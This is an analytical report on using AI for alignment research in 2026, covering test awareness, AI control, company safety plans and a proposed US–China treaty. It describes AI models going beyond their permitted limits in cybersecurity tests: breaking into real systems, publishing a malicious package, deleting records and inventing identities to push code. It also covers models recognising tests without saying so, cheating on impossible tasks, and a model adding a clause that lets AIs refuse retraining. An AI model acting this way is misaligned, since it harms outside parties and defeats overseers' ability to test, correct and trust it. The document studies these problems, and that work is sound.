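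A worst case shows why this matters. Let $s$ be the share of test cases in which the model's choices depend on suspecting a test, and suppose that it always behaves well in those cases. If it misbehaves in a share $q$ of the others, the test will show a rate of

$$(1-s)\,q, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{\text{observed rate}}{1-s}.$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and always behaves well in the share $s$ where it suspects a test, then its rate of misbehavior when it doesn't suspect one is 1.8% if $s$ is 43%, and 25% if $s$ is 96%. The UK result doesn't establish that $s$ is as high as 96%, because it counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test. The model may also suspect tests in real use. If it did so as often as in testing, and always behaved well when it did, the observed rate would be a fair estimate of how often it misbehaves in real use.

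Suspecting that a scenario is a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may reason that no real person can be hurt. So developers can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that the true rate of misbehavior is higher than the measured rate.

Testers also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable sentences. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't mention it.

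Other companies have the same problem. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for UK AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. This weakens Shah's case for optimism, which depended on AI reasoning staying readable.

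### Attacks on real systems

In mid-2026, several organisations discovered that models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. Most of the known cases involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network.

| Tester | Model | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database |
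| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic | An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Anthropic | An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support the change |
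| UK AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | Took two actions outside the limits of the test in a single run |
| OpenAI | Several of its own models | Broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic described a fourth case, from January, in a longer assessment in September. In all four cases, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's faulty set-up had left a connection open. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models carried out the Hugging Face breach autonomously during safety testing.

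The British case was different because the testers had given the models internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used made-up identities to press a volunteer software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

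The testers in both the Anthropic and the UK cases had switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual when measuring a model's full ability. Anthropic considers such behaviour by Claude unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking it to attack anything.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%. Even that range assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

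### Recklessness more than scheming

Anthropic first thought that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The investigators reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed separate copies of the model the same computer output one piece at a time, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

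Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, which Anthropic calls *biased reasoning*, and had been willing to do harm to finish its task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, and it attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that it lacked permission. The internal research model stopped on its own, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped by luck.

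*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions about the UK incident. In simulated copies of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

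None of this fits the usual idea of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal other than the one it was given. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. In the UK incident, Mythos 5 did deceive people and made its earlier activity look harmless when someone challenged it, but it did so to complete the exercise its testers had set.

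A model that behaves like an unscrupulous employee is still a poor choice for safety research. If a developer asked it to show that a new system is safe, it might interpret every ambiguous result in the way that lets it finish the job, and believe, or at least write, that it had been fair. The error could look like slop, but it would come from the model's determination to finish, so a more intelligent model wouldn't necessarily make it less often.

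### Tasks with no honest solution

Mistakes in the UK test's instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so this can't be the full explanation.

Anthropic then built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the agents had a legitimate way to raise their scores, a monitor found cheating in only 2.4% of the agents' records. The tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly, but agents that rarely cheat on average can still cheat often on the hardest tasks.

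Suppose that 5% of a laboratory's tasks have no honest solution, and that an agent cheats on 30% of those and on 1% of the rest. It cheats on about 2.5% of tasks overall, but about 60% of the cheating happens on the impossible ones. Alignment research probably has more impossible tasks than ordinary programming does, because nobody knows beforehand whether a proposed method can work, so a trustworthy researcher has to be willing to report that a method failed.

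### Sabotage and an unrequested clause

UK AISI has also tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research if they had a realistic chance to do so unnoticed. None of the four models did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. This is quite encouraging for the use of AI as an automated alignment researcher, though a model that suspected a test would have had good reason to behave well.

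A model's work can go wrong without obvious sabotage. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, to write training documents that would make another model strongly corrigible, even in extreme cases. Opus added an unrequested clause allowing a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent.

The experiment then tested whether the trained model would consent to objectionable retraining. The model never consented, no matter how much of the material Lundqvist used, although the same technique had worked for other unintuitive beliefs. When Lundqvist pressed Opus for an explanation, it said it had added the clause itself and had no reason for the addition in its notes.

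Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse on tasks it doesn't like. This is only one anecdote, and a careless mistake would also explain it. But a less persistent researcher might have concluded that the technique doesn't work for corrigibility. The motive hardly matters to someone who builds on that conclusion, and a test for deliberate sabotage could miss the mistake.

### How much safety work laboratories already leave to AI

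Leike says Claude writes almost all of his team's research code, but that doesn't show how much of the research AI does. A person who writes no code may still choose the question, design the experiment and decide whether to believe the result. The number of lines also doesn't measure their importance, since a single misplaced clause can ruin an experiment.

Anthropic's search for further incidents is a clearer example of the work it delegates to Claude. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 380 working years. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

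Finding all four incidents was a useful but weak check on the method, because a search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Claude was also looking for misconduct by other versions of Claude, so it might share their blind spots. An earlier, narrower search by AI agents had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

AI also has a part in judging the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a real example of a safety assessment, and it includes a review of the assessment by Claude. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim:

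- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments in which people tried to train misaligned models make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that Anthropic actually used was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- Tests of the models themselves make it unlikely.

None of the four arguments is enough by itself to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. If so, the argument from testing would be weaker, and probably the one from earlier models too, since Anthropic tested those models in similar ways. Bowkis and colleagues warned about this problem of shared assumptions, and here it appears in a document that a company uses to judge its models.

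Outside review can help if the reviewers can see enough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic later gave METR much wider access to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, including permission for staff to share confidential information.

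### Why the tests gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents. The right test might have caught it, as Bowman's claim about thorough testing implies, but nobody had thought to try a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has now added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

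Anthropic also had difficulty finding the cause, which is an essential step in Bowman's plan. It searched its training data and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning didn't become more common during the reinforcement learning runs Anthropic examined, so the company doesn't think training directly rewarded the fault. More alignment training did reduce biased reasoning on a held-out test. A developer may therefore be able to weaken a fault it can't explain, but it will have less reason to expect the improvement to last.

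Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly in both the incidents and the later tests, but the two give very different impressions of how common the problem is. Anthropic found seven harmful runs among 481 million transcripts, while Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in about 80% of runs of the impossible exercise. In most of the transcripts the model had no chance to attack anyone, whereas Anthropic designed the exercise to tempt it. Neither figure is the chance that a model will do something similar during a year of alignment research. To estimate that, a developer would need to know how often the research creates the same temptation.

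After the incidents, testers mostly improved their containment. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It then restricted internet access, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designs them, and announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. Anthropic added monitors that can block actions as they happen, which it reports reliably catch this kind of behaviour. It also set security requirements for outside partners. These measures make another such incident less likely even if models behave no better, which is how control should work.

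It is less clear whether the models themselves have improved. Anthropic attributes at least part of the newer models' better conduct to changes in training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 had said the same during the real attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says its environment is simulated.

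## Whether usable AI would buy time, and who would spend it on safety

A developer that can't tell whether its newest model behaves better or only recognises tests more often needs time to find out. Usable AI could make a slowdown easier to justify, enforce and bear. But someone still has to decide to slow down, and the AI's labour won't help safety much if companies use nearly all of it to build the next model.

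### Two feedback loops

Once AI does much of the research that makes AI more capable, each advance speeds up the next. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a second feedback loop that could keep this one in check. People use the AI they already have under control to strengthen safeguards, assess risks and make it easier to restrain AI development, and those improvements let them safely use the next, more capable AI. The safety loop can either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. Restraint also limits safety work, which can't draw on better AI while capabilities stand still.

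Some people think AI labour will be useless or unsafe until humans make a radical advance in alignment by themselves. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, which would probably require a long global pause. Carlsmith thinks such views carry a heavy burden of proof, because acting on them would mean giving up the most powerful tool available while capabilities researchers kept using it.

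### Four ways to gain time

The most direct way to gain time is to produce convincing evidence of danger, since leaders who believe it may choose to stop. Automated researchers could run far more tests than people can, but even many tests may not settle the question, as Anthropic (2026) found with biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. AI could speed up tests that run on computers much more than trials that have to wait for people to grow cells.

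AI could also help build tools that let rivals check whether others are keeping an agreement. Carlsmith's examples include monitoring devices on chips and inspections that don't expose trade secrets. These tools matter because a government that fears cheating has a reason to refuse a deal even if it would like everyone to slow down. AI labour might shorten the design work, but governments would still have to manufacture the devices, install them and agree on who may inspect what.

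Better security gains time by protecting a developer's lead. A company that pauses for six months loses more of its lead if a rival can steal its latest model during the pause. AI could help by finding flaws in software, and perhaps by proving that important programs are free of certain kinds of flaws. In August 2026 more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for joint defence against AI-related cyber threats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026). Joint defence is easy for companies to support because it protects their business whether or not anyone slows down.

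Finally, usable AI could make a pause less of a sacrifice, because a company that stops training new models can keep selling the ones it has, and society can keep finding uses for them. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects even AI frozen at its mid-2026 level to transform the economy over twenty years about as much as the internet did. However, a good model also makes its successor look more profitable, which gives companies a reason not to pause.

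Carlsmith suggests that if people can hold back only for a limited time, they should save that time for the sweet spot, when AI is already very useful for safety but can't yet disempower humanity. But how long people are willing to hold back may not be fixed. Early restraint gives governments and companies practice at coordinating, and people have good reason to doubt a developer that races "to the brink of destruction" while promising to hold back at the last moment.

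### Whether control hides the warnings

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks that AI control, one of the usual ways of making early AI safe, could leave humanity with less time. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, he argues that control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, he thinks control may prevent the medium-sized incidents that would have frightened people into acting, without stopping the very large ones.

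Kulveit points out that the world already resists takeover. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is hard whether or not an AI company has good safeguards. So he expects that in most cases where control stops a misaligned AI, the rest of society would have stopped it anyway and learned something from the attempt. The public learns much less when a company blocks the attempt internally. Kulveit expects the company to report that its safety systems worked as designed, if it reports anything.

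He compares control to a dam that holds back small and medium floods. People see that the river no longer floods and build houses beside it, and then a flood arrives that is too big for the dam.

One commenter replied that the most dangerous things an AI could do would never become public incidents. A scheming AI might secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers or sabotage alignment research, and if the company didn't catch it, nobody would. Only an escape might alarm the public more if it succeeded than if the company caught it, and a capable AI would probably stay hidden until it had a good chance of winning. The commenter also values control for other reasons, such as keeping a schemer from taking over the computers that alignment research depends on.

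Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. Aviation became safe partly because crashes happened in public and forced states to regulate, even where engineers already knew about the faults. He doubted that an AI company would shut down after catching its own model launching unauthorised copies. Another commenter objected that it is wrong to let a disaster happen because you expect people to learn from it. Kulveit said he wasn't advocating that anyone create warnings, though he does count losing them as a downside of control.

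The argument depends on how much people change after a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that early AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that control halves this chance. Suppose also that control lowers the chance of a medium-sized public incident from 30% to 10%, and that the later risk from superintelligence is 40% if no such incident happens.

| Later risk after a public incident | Total risk without control | Total risk with control |
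|---|---|---|
| 36% (people change a little) | 41.9% | 41.1% |
| 32% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| 20% (people change a lot) | 37.3% | 39.6% |

With these numbers, control does more harm than good only if an incident cuts the later risk by more than a fifth. So how people respond to an incident matters a lot, and there were several in 2026 to learn from.

### What people did after the 2026 incidents

Among AI companies, OpenAI reacted most strongly to the discovery that AI models had broken into outside systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, during a review of how its agents had used the internet. Two days after announcing that pause, it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers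 had raised safety concerns. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists no comparable halt at Google, Meta or Anthropic.

The September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, so it must have begun several days before OpenAI announced it on 26 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company tightened its security and cut off internet access for frontier training before resuming. The pause was about an eighth as long as the three months that Hobbhahn's imagined company was willing to wait.

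Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was open to a voluntary slowdown with other leading companies (Mills, 2026, *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to check their safety, and Anthropic began doing this without waiting for others.

The US government's main measure, a presidential order in June, came before the first of these disclosures. It asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing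 framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Britain's AISI set out the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed, which it planned to develop with industry.

Kulveit was partly right about disclosure. Google confirmed in September, only after a newspaper asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal on 18 June. The public learned of it on 24 September from the prime minister, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Anthropic did better, since it found its first three incidents by searching its own records and then published them.

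Kulveit was also right that incidents outside a company get a response. The commenter who debated him hadn't expected public accidents until it was too late, yet several happened while the harm was still small. But Kulveit hoped such incidents would lead humanity to take serious action, and the main practical result so far is that companies and testers have improved containment. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against him to some extent, because concerns raised inside the company were enough to hold back a product, though public attention was intense at the time.

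If OpenAI lost 11 days of progress in September, that would hardly affect when anyone builds superintelligence. The August pause may have set the company back further. The tighter security could matter for longer, and an incident that hurt many people might produce a very different reaction. But nothing companies or governments did in the months after July suggests that a modest incident will by itself give safety researchers the months or years they want.

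### Where the AI labour would go

Even a company that gained time might not use it for safety. The writer Michael Dickens doubts that companies would assign most of their human-level AI to alignment, because most of their human researchers already work on capabilities. He asks why, if it will make sense to put most of the AI workforce on alignment, it doesn't make sense to put most of the human workforce there now.

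Companies could answer that today's AI is far from dangerous and that they will put safety first when the danger is close. Dickens doubts this because these companies already take risks to keep up with their rivals. When one of them builds human-level AI, the next will probably be only months behind, so the leader will still have competition as an excuse for taking risks. A company that intends to put safety first later could prove it by doing more for safety now.

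One reader replied that companies may not need to change their priorities. If a company gives 5% of its resources to alignment both now and later, its alignment workforce will grow enormously as AI labour becomes cheap. Like Greenblatt, the reader thought the extra labour might also help alignment more than capabilities. The reader still thought that pausing at about human-level AI for even a few years would improve the situation massively, but considered such a pause unlikely.

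The race between alignment and capabilities gives an idea of how much the share matters. Suppose a company raises alignment's share of its research labour from 5% to $x$, and that the speed of research grows with the square root of the labour. If $g$ is the ratio of the two speed-ups when the shares stay the same, then

$$\frac{a}{c} = g\sqrt{\frac{x/(1-x)}{0.05/0.95}}.$$

In the earlier example, in which alignment needed twenty years and superintelligence ten, this ratio had to exceed 2. If AI helps both kinds of research equally ($g = 1$), a company has to raise the share from 5% to a little over 17% to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research only four times as fast ($g = 0.4$), the share has to be about 57%.

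So a small share could be enough, but only if alignment is easier than in this example or benefits much more from AI. The calculation also covers only one company. A company that gave 57% of its AI labour to alignment would slow its own capabilities research, and a rival that stayed at 5% could reach superintelligence first.

### What the company plans have in common

All three leading companies have described some form of bootstrapping. OpenAI described the most direct version in 2023, a human-level automated researcher with a dedicated team to build it. A later OpenAI safety document says the company may deploy risky models only in constrained environments or to trusted users. A commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that, read literally, this would let OpenAI keep using a model internally for alignment work after finding that it was scheming.

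Anthropic's plan relies on scalable oversight. Bowman's account of it, which Carlsmith cites, has a section on making the AI "do our homework". Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan uses a similar idea called amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge another AI's work. Under this plan, the company would first try to give the model good aims, and also put safeguards around the model in case that failed.

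Dickens considers Google's plan the best that any leading company has published, but counts at least eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. Some of the conditions can be met in more than one way. For example, one is met if the first automated researcher is aligned, if its misalignment is easy to spot, or if it doesn't need to be aligned.

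Dickens wants plans to have more such alternatives at every level. If three approaches each had a 43% chance of working and were independent, there would be about an 82% chance that at least one worked. The real chance would be lower because the approaches would tend to succeed or fail together. Most will work if alignment turns out to be easy, and most will fail if scheming AI can fool its testers. The original eight conditions also tend to hold or fail together, so 43% is too pessimistic an estimate of the chance that all of them hold. Dickens recognises that this joint probability matters more than the number of conditions, but nobody knows what it is.

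An approach that doesn't rely on AI researchers, such as an enforceable international halt, adds more protection than another method of supervising them. None of the three bootstrapping plans can bring about such a halt by itself, because one company can't halt the others.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the company's safeguards to levels of AI capability. If a model was about to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment until they were. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

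Anthropic gave three reasons. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, such as the one for biological weapons, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

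Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who study AI companies' safety policies, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive pause. They report the company's argument that if it stopped while others went on, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

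The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's better ones if the cost is similar. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for bad conduct by people or models, which is the sort of work that usable AI could do. The goals aren't binding, though Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress.

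A less noticed change affects automated research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is higher. It applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. At that point Anthropic commits only to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap, and recommends that the industry provide a strong argument for safety. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company may already be near that level. Anthropic's policy page lists three further versions by the end of May, so the details may have changed.

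Security commitments also weakened. Hobbhahn's minimum requirements include the fourth of five security levels, which Anthropic now lists only as a recommendation for the industry.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were less harsh. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they criticise the company for letting people believe that the promise was firm.

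Williams and Freund also regret the lost signal to governments, which would have paid attention if Anthropic had stopped development because of the danger. A report in which the company admits the risk is too high, and then explains why it is going ahead anyway, won't have the same effect. And if the real problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds them all.

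### What a published plan is evidence of

A published plan is good evidence of what a company has thought about, and it lets critics hold the company to it. Anthropic credits its policy with speeding up its work on safeguards, and other companies copied the policy within months. By early 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring large developers to publish similar documents.

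Plans are much weaker evidence of what a company will do when safety becomes expensive. OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of its computing power and, by Kahn's account, never delivered it. Anthropic promised to pause and withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. But OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026, so a company can also act better than its written record suggests. Both pauses followed security failures that embarrassed OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of whether it would stop a model that was behaving well and making money.

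Figures on resources would be more informative, but outsiders have very few. OpenAI's promise of 20% was unusually specific. Anthropic didn't commit to a minimum number of staff or level of investment for its roadmap, though Williams and Freund suggest it could have. The most useful number for bootstrapping would be the share of AI research labour that goes to alignment, reported regularly and independently checked. A company could publish this share without revealing how its models work, and the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies could verify it. If the share rose as AI became more capable, Dickens's objection would be much weaker.

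### The Plan A deal

The main alternative to trusting companies with this choice is an agreement between governments. The AI Futures Project described one in July 2026 in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group's proposed treaty between the United States and China assumes that neither side trusts the other, so each must be able to detect cheating. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, sets out the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

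1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.
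4. They let AI improve under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.
5. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, inside data centres they can't escape from, until people can trust them with more. In the scenario this happens around 2040.

Rodriguez and Cox say the monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars at first, and would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish nearly all their research methods, so that outsiders can check for unsafe practices. If the deal collapsed, data centres built after it was made would be destroyed, since otherwise the race would resume with far more computing power than before.

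The group counts on the deal for only about a decade, partly because it expects the deal to fail eventually. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years, and the US–Russian limits on nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Hidden chips also limit how long the deal could work. The group calculates that a country concealing 1.5% of its computing power would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion in secret, but this assumes that algorithms improve slowly. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds every year, the hidden 1.5% could do within four years what the country's whole supply could do at the start. The group therefore wants to slow down algorithmic progress as well.

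Plan A doesn't remove the need for safely usable AI. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed could solve it in a few years. The deal would give governments time to make those AIs trustworthy, whereas a company in a race might have only months.

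### Objections to the deal

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted a stricter agreement, in which governments would restrict the publication of advances in AI. The commenter feared that researchers would discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres would then no longer help. Kokotajlo, who favours transparency, replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments shared the discovery, each could secretly use it.

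Others would limit the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, which one commenter thought could gain 15 to 30 years. The scenario also lists a longer pause, called Plan S, as a serious option that might be better than Plan A. Supporters of Plan S want to use the time to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo doubts that this could reach most people even within sixty years.

A consultant the group paid to criticise the scenario thought it moved too fast. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and people hand over control to AI in 2040, which leaves ordinary citizens almost no time to understand the decision or consent to it. The consultant also thought the group exaggerated the race with China, arguing that both governments may become cautious because AI threatens their power at home, and that talk of an inevitable race could help cause one. The consultant thought domestic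 regulation should come first, and that a treaty would be more durable if it built on existing laws.

Kokotajlo now also thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first, which would slow China too, and then invite China to match it. Among smaller measures, he suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. This would limit the capabilities loop without a treaty, but a company could still use the whole 20% for capabilities research.

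Plan A faces a divided Congress, tense relations with China, and a Trump administration that has only recently accepted the idea of AI safety, as Axios' *First look* notes. Its authors, who acknowledge these difficulties, give it or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. On those figures, there is at most a 17% chance that the world both makes such a deal and avoids total catastrophe. Without such a deal, any time for alignment would have to come from weaker laws, narrower agreements or the companies themselves.
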